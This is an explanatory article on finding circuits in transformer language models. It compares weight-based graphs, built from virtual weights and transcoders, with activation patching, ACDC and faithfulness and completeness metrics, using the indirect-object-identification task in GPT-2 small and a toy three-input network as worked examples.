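# Cheap circuit discovery in neural networks: graphs built from weights compared with activation patching

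## What a circuit is and why finding one is expensive

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network's computation that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Finding circuits is a central task of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a network has learned. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) give the usual formal definition in *Unboxing the Black Box*. They represent the network as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of units (nodes) and E is the set of weighted connections between them (edges). A circuit is a subgraph that carries out one coherent piece of the computation.

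Researchers have two main ways of finding a circuit's edges. In activation patching, they take an activation, a value the network computes on a particular input, replace it with its value on another input, and see how the output changes. Alternatively, they can multiply together the weights, the numbers fixed by training, to calculate how strongly one unit feeds another. Weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, so in principle one calculation serves for every behaviour. In practice, most methods called "weight-based" still use activations somewhere, and how much compute they need and what their graphs mean depend heavily on where they use them.

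### The residual stream and its graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, whose several heads move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately through a row of neurons. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Writing a(l) and m(l) for the outputs of the attention block and the MLP in layer l,

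r(l) = r(l−1) + a(l) + m(l), where r(0) is the embedding.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final stream is a sum, the logits are a sum as well. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) splits them into contributions from each head, each MLP and the original embedding. Layer normalisation rescales the stream by an amount that depends on the input, so the sum is exact only when the scale is fixed at its value for a given prompt. That value is computed from activations, so even this breakdown requires more than the weights.

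Adding each component's output to the residual stream also makes the graph dense. The output of a head in layer 2 is still in the stream at layer 9 unless something in between has cancelled it, so that head has a direct edge to every component in the layers above it. Elhage and colleagues describe the strength of such an edge as a virtual weight, which is the matrix the later component reads with multiplied by the matrix the earlier one writes with, and doesn't depend on the model's input.

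Attention fits the scheme only partly. A head determines which tokens to draw information from, and it separately transforms that information. The transformation is a fixed matrix, but the attention pattern comes from a softmax over the tokens in the prompt, so it changes with each prompt. The weights therefore determine what a head would pass along from a token it attended to, but not which tokens it attends to.

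The number of edges depends on what counts as a node. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists the options: whole heads and MLPs, the separate query, key and value inputs of each head, single neurons, or a fresh copy of every unit for each token position. The paper works with about 32,000 edges for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The exact count is 32,491 if each of the 144 heads has three inputs, each MLP has one and the final output has one, with an edge into every input from the embedding and from each head and MLP that precedes it. If single neurons are the nodes, there are over 620 million neuron-to-neuron edges alone, because each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons and there are 66 pairs of layers.

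### A sample behaviour: indirect object identification

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". A simple rule solves the task: output the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

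Their main task metric is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since e^3.56 ≈ 35. The metric suits circuit work because it is linear in the final residual stream (again with the normalisation scale held fixed), so projecting any component's output onto the difference between the two names' unembedding vectors gives that component's direct share of the score. The metric ignores anything that raises both names' logits equally, so a circuit found with it explains why the model prefers Mary to John but need not explain why it predicts a name at all. In the same data, the right name received an average probability of only 49%.

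The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 attention heads, which at the token positions where they matter make up 1.1% of all pairs of head and position. Its core works in three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", mark that name as a repeat.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where they turn the next group of heads away from "John".
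3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Some heads in the other classes make the right answer less likely. Others, the backup name movers, do little until a researcher disables the regular name movers, and then take over their job. So testing for a circuit can change the circuit itself. Wang and colleagues did not investigate the MLPs, which they left running throughout.

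To see what the heads contributed, the researchers needed a comparison text with the same grammar but without the answer, so they filled the same templates with three unrelated names. A simpler change is to replace the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer. Most methods depend on a matched pair like this, with a clean input that shows the behaviour and a corrupted input altered so that the right answer changes.

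IOI is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it with GPT-2 small because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because earlier circuit work provides a comparison. (The 79.7% accuracy reported there is a different measure from the 99.3% above, which only counts how often the correct name is ahead of the other one.) Because researchers keep reusing IOI, much of the evidence on circuit discovery comes from one tidy task in a model that is tiny by present standards.

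### Superposition, and dictionaries that try to undo it

A network's architecture defines its heads and neurons, but each one doesn't necessarily do a single recognisable job. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this is French") than it has dimensions.

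In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in very small networks. They trained a model to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the model kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse (rarely active), it stored more than two, along overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, because a readout of one feature also picks up features that overlap with it.

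Sparsity makes superposition tolerable. With two features, for example, a network can store one as a positive number and the other as a negative number on the same line. If the two are almost never active together, ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, recovers the first from the stored number and the second from its negative. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show that as the two features get sparser, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all of their variance, while the best linear readout recovers at most half. They also warn against the common inference that polysemantic neurons prove superposition, since features at right angles to each other also produce such neurons when their directions don't line up with individual neurons.

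If features overlap, one can try to learn their directions from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this for the activations at one place in the network. It takes an activation vector x and computes

z = ReLU(Ex + e)
x̂ = Dz + d

The encoder E turns x into a list z of feature activations, usually many times longer than x, and the decoder D approximately reconstructs x from z. The terms e and d are biases. Each row of E determines how active one feature is, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty that keeps most of z at zero. Some variants use other activation functions or enforce sparsity in other ways. The researcher chooses the length of z, and a column of D may not be a direction the network uses, so Shi and colleagues prefer to call the entries of z "latents".

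A transcoder has the same two equations and a different target. In Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, x is the input to an MLP layer, and the decoder has to produce that layer's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − (Dz + d)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. An SAE describes what is present at one point, whereas a transcoder stands in for a step of the computation, and this is what makes it useful for building graphs from weights. Dunefsky and colleagues show that feature i in one transcoder contributes to feature j in a later one by

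zᵢ × (Dᵢ · E′ⱼ)

where Dᵢ is the decoder column of the earlier feature and E′ⱼ the encoder row of the later one. The activation zᵢ depends on the prompt. The dot product does not: it is a virtual weight between two features. With SAEs before and after an MLP there is no such clean split, because the path between them runs through the MLP's own neurons, whose response varies with the input.

A transcoder graph therefore needs activations to train the dictionary and to find which features matter on a given prompt, but not to multiply the weights. Shi and colleagues note that the virtual weight is a property of the transcoder and describes the network only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the MLP well. They add that the formula omits the later feature's threshold and covers only the direct path through the residual stream, with attention patterns held constant.

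Weights are hard to read even with good features, because the features all still interact through one narrow stream. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer transformer. On the direct path from the token "IN" to the next-token prediction, the largest virtual weight goes to the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Writing out every virtual weight in that model turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million numbers.

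### A network small enough to check by hand

A single feature with three inputs is enough to compare the methods on:

t = ReLU(2a + b + 3c − 2), and the output is y = t.

Features a, b and c come from earlier in the network. The numbers 2, 1 and 3 are the virtual weights of their edges into t. The −2 is a bias, so t becomes active only when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 2.

| Input | a | b | c | 2a + b + 3c − 2 | y |
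|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The behaviour to explain is that y is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The largest virtual weight is c's, but c is zero on both inputs.

### What a search costs

The basic unit of compute is the forward pass, one run of the network on one prompt. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, gives a figure of about 2 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) per parameter per token. A backward pass works from the output towards the input and computes gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if each internal value changed slightly. It takes about 4 operations per parameter per token, as many as two forward passes. The research group Epoch AI likewise found backward-to-forward ratios between 1:1 and 3:1, with 2:1 typical.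 That ratio is probably a little high for circuit work, because half of the backward operations compute gradients for the weights, which can be skipped when only gradients for activations are needed. A backward pass also needs memory for intermediate values, and keeping all of them takes about 21 megabytes per token in a 64-layer model with a stream 8,192 numbers wide.

The direct way to test an edge is to disrupt it and run the network again, which takes one forward pass per edge per prompt. Testing the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small on a modest set of 100 prompts takes 3.2 million passes, nearly all of them on edges that turn out not to matter. On a task about comparing years, the automated search of Conmy and colleagues kept 68 of those edges. Larger models have more edges, and each pass takes more computation. Counted the same way, a model with 80 layers of 64 heads has about 40 million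 edges, some 1,200 times as many as GPT-2 small. If it has 70 billion parameters, each pass takes about 560 times as much computation, and the whole search takes nearly 700,000 times as much.

Not every cost recurs, though. A researcher who patches activations pays for each task afresh. A feature dictionary is a cost paid once per model, after which any number of tasks can draw on it, so for N tasks

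total cost = cost per model + N × cost per task.

The one-off computation can be very large. Shi and colleagues report that Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. A method whose final step takes little compute can therefore be a poor choice for someone who wants a single circuit.

The dictionary may also be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement and found that about 200 ordinary MLP neurons accounted for almost all of the behaviour, a circuit as sparse as those built from SAE features. The tasks were simple and templated, so the result may not hold for harder ones.

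None of these units measures human time. Conmy and colleagues saw manual inspection as a major obstacle to studying larger models, but their algorithm automates only the search for edges. Someone must still choose the behaviour, write the prompts and work out what the remaining nodes do, and most of that work has to be repeated for each new task.

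## Measuring connections by activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the steps of activation patching with a question about landmarks:

1. Write two matched prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" (clean) and "The Louvre is in" (corrupted).
2. Run the model on both and store the activations.
3. Run it again on one prompt, but overwrite one activation, say the output of a single MLP, with its value from the other prompt. Later layers recompute as usual.
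4. Record the change in the output, for example in the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other unit of interest.

The procedure uses activations throughout. The weights matter only because the model needs them to run.

To compare effects across prompts, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put them on a common scale. When a clean activation goes into the corrupted run,

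effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted),

where LD is the logit difference. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean answer completely.

### Patching the three-input network

The network from the previous section computes y = ReLU(2a + b + 3c − 2). The clean input is (a, b, c) = (1, 1, 0), and the corrupted input is (0, 1, 0). Each row below shows one change to the clean run.

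| Change | 2a + b + 3c − 2 | y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Patch a with its corrupted value, 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Patch b with its corrupted value, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch c with its corrupted value, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set b to zero | 0 | 0 |

Patching therefore finds only the edge from a. The behaviour also depends on b, since 2a only brings the sum up to the threshold and adding b raises it above. Patching misses b because b equals 1 on both inputs, so copying it from one run to the other changes nothing. Patching finds only the edges that carry the difference between two prompts, which can be far fewer than the edges the behaviour depends on.

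The same thing happens in language models. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can locate units that deal with Merkel or Biden, but not units that detect a question about political leaders or indicate that the answer should be a country, because those units behave the same way on both prompts.

A ranking of edges by virtual weight would put c first, yet neither patching nor zeroing it has any effect.

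Setting activations to zero would detect b, but zero is an arbitrary value that a unit in a real network may never take. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method on indirect object identification (IOI), perhaps because later units rely on a unit's average output as a constant. They instead replaced activations with their averages over the prompts with three unrelated names. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would have kept the signal they wanted to remove.

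### Corrupting a clean run and repairing a corrupted one

Patching can go in either direction. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the unit's clean value is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can give quite different results.

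In the small network, noising and denoising both identify a. Now suppose the corrupted input is (0, 0, 0), so that a and b both differ from their clean values. Noising either one takes y from 1 to 0, so noising identifies both. Denoising identifies neither, because restoring a alone brings the sum to 0, restoring b alone brings it to −1, and y stays at 0 in both cases. The network acts as an AND gate, which needs both inputs. With an OR gate, where either input is enough, the results reverse. Noising one input doesn't change the output because the other input keeps it on, while denoising either one restores the output.

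Backup heads work roughly like OR gates, so noising makes the heads they back up look less important. The compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving 30% observable.

Denoising can also miss parts of a circuit, because a successful patch may reveal only one cross-section and leave out everything before it. In a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early head copies "Nobel" to the next position and a later neuron takes both words as input. Restoring the neuron's clean value restores the answer, since that value already includes the head's contribution. Restoring the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is still corrupted.

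A large effect doesn't prove that a unit is *the* mechanism, since other routes might produce the same change. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends testing in both directions as a practical way to reduce this uncertainty.

### From nodes to edges

Patching a node changes the input of everything after it. If patching head A affects the output, A may act on the output directly or through a later head B, and the experiment doesn't show which. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes A's value only along chosen routes.

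Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the idea to any set of paths. Their example has two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. The input x reaches the output by four routes, and giving each route its own copy of x yields

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

To test the route through both layers, we put the corrupted input in x₃ and the clean input in the other three places. This method is exact but takes a lot of compute, because n layers of this kind have 2ⁿ paths. The 24 attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small would give about 17 million paths.

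Searches usually test single edges instead. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can subtract the sender's clean output from one receiver's input and add the sender's corrupted output. Every other receiver still gets the clean output.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards through the IOI circuit in this way. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits, letting the effect pass through MLPs but not through other heads. Patching three of the heads, which they called name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching two others raised it. They then patched paths into the name movers' queries, which help determine where a head attends, and found the four S-inhibition heads. When Zhang and Nanda patched whole head outputs on the same task, only one of the three name movers showed a clear effect on the logit difference. They concluded that finding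 the full circuit requires path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

### ACDC

In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated this backward search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It works as follows:

1. Start with a circuit H that contains the whole graph G, and choose a threshold τ.
2. Order the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Remove an edge temporarily by giving the receiver the sender's corrupted output.
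4. Measure how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, using KL divergence (a distance between probability distributions that is zero when they match). Delete the edge for good if

   KL(G, H without the edge) − KL(G, H) < τ.

   Otherwise put it back.
5. Stop after the last node, and return what remains of H.

Connections that ACDC deletes stay deleted in all later tests, so the order of testing matters. When both inputs to an OR gate are on, removing the first one tested has no effect, so ACDC deletes it. Removing the second would then change the output, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit contains only the input tested second. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a toy OR gate and found that the order of the heads affected their results in a two-layer language model.

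The threshold sets the size of the circuit. On IOI with τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, but it left out the negative name movers, the heads that push against the right answer. With τ = 0.00398 it kept 443 of 32,923 edges. This brought in the negative heads, along with a number of heads that the manual study had not listed. (The total is 432 higher than the count in the previous section, which is what one gets by adding an edge from each head's query, key and value to its output.)

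The algorithm does not determine the right τ. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tried 11 values for each of five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, and picked one by weighing circuit size against KL divergence. Moving to the next value up or down changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two or three.

### Why the runs multiply

Each edge needs its own forward pass on every prompt, so testing E edges on n prompts takes about E × n passes, plus a few to store the activations. ACDC tests each edge at most once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) therefore overstate the growth when they write, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, that ACDC's passes grow exponentially with the number of nodes.

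The nine-head IOI run took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU. It used 50 prompts from one template and treated each head as having a single input, which cuts the graph to 11,611 edges, counted as before. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues timed ACDC on a more varied set of IOI prompts. ACDC took 5.2 hours with 200 prompts and 11.3 hours with 400 on one H100, a faster GPU. At that rate, 100,000 prompts would take nearly four months, though they did not run ACDC on that many. They also counted 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, about 118 times as many as in GPT-2 small. Each pass through CodeLlama-13B also takes over 100 times as much computation.

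The AutoCircuit library, released with *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), ran ACDC significantly faster than the original software on a small two-layer model. But each edge still has to be tested on every prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues used AutoCircuit on models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with 1,050 prompts per circuit. Their largest graphs had 80,581 edges, which comes to about 85 million prompt-level tests for one circuit. The whole pipeline took about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits, and they report that this limited how many thresholds and repeat runs they could try. Researchers estimate patching effects with gradients mainly to avoid this much computation.

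### The choice of corrupted prompt

Since patching traces a difference between prompts, a researcher has to decide which difference to trace. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI prompt. Adapted to the clean prompt "Mary and John … John", where the answer is "Mary", they include:

| Corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the answer, and its position |
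| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the answer, with its position held fixed |
| Mary and John … Alice | Whether any name repeats |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the parts that depend on the names |

They advise small changes while exploring, to narrow down what each unit tracks, and wider ones when checking a finished circuit.

Some researchers avoid writing a second prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word, using 500 IOI prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When the metric was the probability of the right name, word swaps detected one of the three name movers, neither of the two duplicate-token heads and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Noise detected no name movers, one duplicate-token head and two S-inhibition heads. On factual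 recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, noise produced a clear peak in the effect of the MLPs around layer 16, which was barely visible with word swaps.

They attribute this to noise giving the layers inputs unlike those in training, which breaks mechanisms that a natural prompt would leave intact. One early head that normally helps with IOI even appeared harmful under noise. They give only tentative evidence for this explanation, but it is a good reason to prefer word swaps.

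ACDC is sensitive to the same choice. Conmy and colleagues tested it on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose true circuits were therefore known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly with corrupted activations. On IOI, corrupted activations worked better: ACDC scored 0.87 with them and 0.54 with zeros at separating the edges of the manual circuit from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When using corrupted activations on the compiled models, the team also had to randomise the position information before ACDC could find units that depend only on a token's position, because those units otherwise have the same value in both prompts.

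A new sample of prompts can change the circuit even when the task and the type of corruption stay the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on a copying task and got circuits that had different edges but performed similarly. A difference between two ACDC circuits is therefore weak evidence that the model uses two mechanisms.

### The work of matching prompts

A corrupted prompt must change the answer and keep everything else the same. It usually has the same number of tokens as the original, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. Templates make such prompts easy to write for IOI. For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs from an existing dataset, and GPT-2 XL answered only 49% of those prompts correctly.

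The two prompts in a pair may call for different answers without changing what the model predicts, so pairs must also be checked against the model's behaviour. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close brackets in code, kept a candidate prompt only if the model gave the corrupted answer a higher logit than the clean one.

Software can help write the prompt pairs. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) generates them by altering facts or rules while preserving the prompt's format and length. This works when a task has a known structure to alter, but someone still has to decide which facts or rules count as the cause. Some tasks have ready-made pairs. The MIB benchmark, which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes, assigns one fixed corrupted input to each prompt. This makes competing methods easier to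 compare, but they all miss whatever those pairs don't test.

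## Scoring a circuit: faithfulness, completeness and size

ACDC returns a circuit at every threshold, so researchers need a separate test of how well a circuit accounts for the behaviour. The test requires choosing prompts, an output measure, a replacement value for each ablated activation, the kind of unit to ablate and a way to count size. Any of these choices can change the result, and someone who has already seen the circuit can pick the ones that make it score well. The choices also determine what a search should look for. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that a set of prompts has no single best circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation and the metric.

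Testing a circuit uses activations even if the graph was built from weights alone, because it requires running the partly ablated model. But each circuit takes only about one forward pass per prompt to test, far fewer than an ACDC search needs.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Let m be the output measure, usually the logit difference, averaged over the prompts. Write m(M) for the full model, m(∅) for the model with every unit ablated, m(C) for the model with everything outside circuit C ablated, and m(M∖C) for the model with only the circuit ablated. Arora and colleagues use these normalised scores:

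faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness is the share of performance that remains without the circuit, so the name is confusing because lower is better. Some papers instead report 1 minus completeness, which *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) calls "kill".

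Take a made-up example:

| Run | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Full model | 3.5 |
| Everything ablated | 0.5 |
| Everything outside the circuit ablated | 2.9 |
| Only the circuit ablated | 0.8 |

Faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, and completeness is (0.8 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.1. There is no natural pass mark, but *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) calls a circuit faithful at 85% or above, so this one would narrowly fail at 80%.

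If one head in the circuit lowers the logit of the right answer, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small, dropping it might raise the circuit's logit difference to 4.1, for a faithfulness of 1.2. A score above 1 means that the circuit's logit difference is larger than the model's, usually because the circuit leaves out parts that reduce it. Such a circuit describes the model no better than one that scores equally far below 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70m that handles one kind of ambiguous sentence. Adding more features moved the score towards 1, slowly and unevenly.

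The score can also become very large when its denominator is close to zero. If ablating everything barely changes the output, there is little performance for a circuit to recover, and noise dominates the ratio. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that marks such scores as invalid.

### Sufficiency and necessity

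Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and completeness tests whether it is necessary. A perfect score is 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, and a circuit can pass either test and fail the other. When the three-input network acts as an AND gate, with (0, 0, 0) as its corrupted input, the circuit that contains only input a scores 0 on both, so it is complete but not faithful. When the network acts as an OR gate, a circuit of one input scores 1 on both, so it is faithful but not complete.

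*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to whole circuits. The smallest circuit with the best completeness needs every edge into each OR gate but only one into each AND gate. A search that optimises only faithfulness or only completeness can therefore remove edges that the other score depends on, which is a good reason to report both.

Backup heads cause the same problem in real models. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a removal effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups, which makes the backups look far more important. When they held various later components at their clean values, so that those components could not compensate, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

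Tests of necessity also need a control, because removing any large set of components does some damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs. On five of their six tasks, removing a circuit of whole heads and MLPs clearly hurt accuracy more than removing the random set. But many of those components were important across tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy, on average, by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit with one search method, and by 5.4 points more with a second. A good necessity score on one task therefore doesn't show that the circuit is specialised for that task. Circuits of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

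### What replaces an ablated activation

| Ablation | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | The unit's average over a set of prompts |
| Resample | The unit's value on another prompt, either random or a matched corrupted one |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions |

In the three-input network with the corrupted input (0, 1, 0), the faithfulness of the circuit that contains only a depends on the values given to b and c. If they get their corrupted values, b stays at 1, the output is 1, and faithfulness is 1. If they are set to zero, the sum reaches the threshold but does not exceed it, so the output is 0 and faithfulness is 0.

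Miller and colleagues found the same effect in a tiny compiled transformer that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only position information, which is the same for every prompt. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which preserves it. ACDC had scored poorly with corrupted activations on the two compiled models because Conmy and colleagues compared its circuits with an answer key that assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used an answer key that assumed the same ablation as the search, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered both circuits perfectly.

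The choice of ablation method also changes the baseline, m(∅). Miller and colleagues tested a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on identifying which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model reduced accuracy to about 33%, which is chance. Resampling reduced it to 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer.

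*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the unit's information about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which may carry false information or be inconsistent with the rest of the network. Only deletion shows how much the unit matters. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use gradient descent, starting from the mean, to look for the constant a* that minimises the ablated model's expected loss. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do better than a*, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the expected losses from constants, and so can't be lower than the smallest of them.

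The loss on IOI is the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling from a random prompt. By this measure, most of the loss measured with these three methods comes from spoofing. The gap was much smaller for matched corrupted prompts, where optimal ablation caused 89% as much loss.

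For whole circuits, the differences were large even against matched prompts. With 1,000 edges, the best circuits under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best under matched prompts, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resampling. The choice of ablation also changed how the manual IOI circuit compared with other circuits. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the manual one, while under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges had 84–85% less.

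The constants in optimal ablation depend on which units are in the circuit, so they need retraining for each candidate, and ACDC can't use them in its search. They are also fitted to the task, so a high score can depend on a contribution from the constants that the circuit doesn't explain. In the three-input network, for example, the best constant for *b* is 1, the value required for *a* to reproduce the output.

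### Nodes or edges, and how to average

Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, using averages at specific token positions. The circuit's logit difference was 87% of the full model's. Miller and colleagues changed one part of this test at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
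| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower (statistically clear only for nodes) |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Much higher |

Ablating edges at the specified positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, and it gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the form its discoverers describe. This recommendation determines whether to ablate nodes or edges, but not whether to use mean or resample ablation.

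Two prompts are enough to show the effect of averaging. Suppose the model's logit differences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%. Prompts where the model's logit difference is near zero dominate the second calculation, and a few of the IOI prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The first calculation is more stable, but it can hide large errors that cancel out. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they advise reporting the worst cases too.

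### Logit difference or KL divergence

The logit difference compares only the two names, so a circuit can score perfectly while rarely predicting either. For example, the model might give "Mary" a probability of 49% and "John" 1.4%, while the circuit gives them 4.9% and 0.14%. KL divergence covers every token, so it would penalise this circuit heavily. It also counts a stronger preference for "Mary" than the model's as an error.

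That makes KL stricter, but not always more relevant. A circuit for choosing between names may not need to reproduce the model's probabilities for "the" or "a". KL also doesn't show whether a mismatch helps or hurts the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues used KL for faithfulness and measured accuracy separately, both with the circuit alone and with the circuit removed. Each of their 75 circuits beat all 100 random edge sets of the same size that they compared it with.

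### Overlap with a known circuit

Researchers can also judge an automated search by how much its result overlaps with a circuit that people have already worked out. This is a weaker test than faithfulness because the known circuit may be incomplete and depends on the ablation its discoverers used. Overlap also counts all units equally, so a circuit can score well with nearly every correct edge but still fail because it lacks the one that carries the signal to the output.

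*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna et al., 2024) tested two gradient-based search methods. Both found circuits that shared most of their nodes with circuits from earlier patching work, but one method's circuits were less faithful. Overlap is also a poor way to judge whether two tasks use the same mechanism. It is a single symmetric number, so it can't show that one task's circuit works on the other task but not vice versa.

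High overlap between two circuits may show only that the same method found them. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap was 0.23 between circuits that two search methods found for the same task, and 0.56 between circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks.

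### Counting size

The whole network has perfect faithfulness and completeness, so neither score means much without the circuit's size. But size depends on the unit used to measure it. The manual IOI circuit contains 18% of the heads but 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position.

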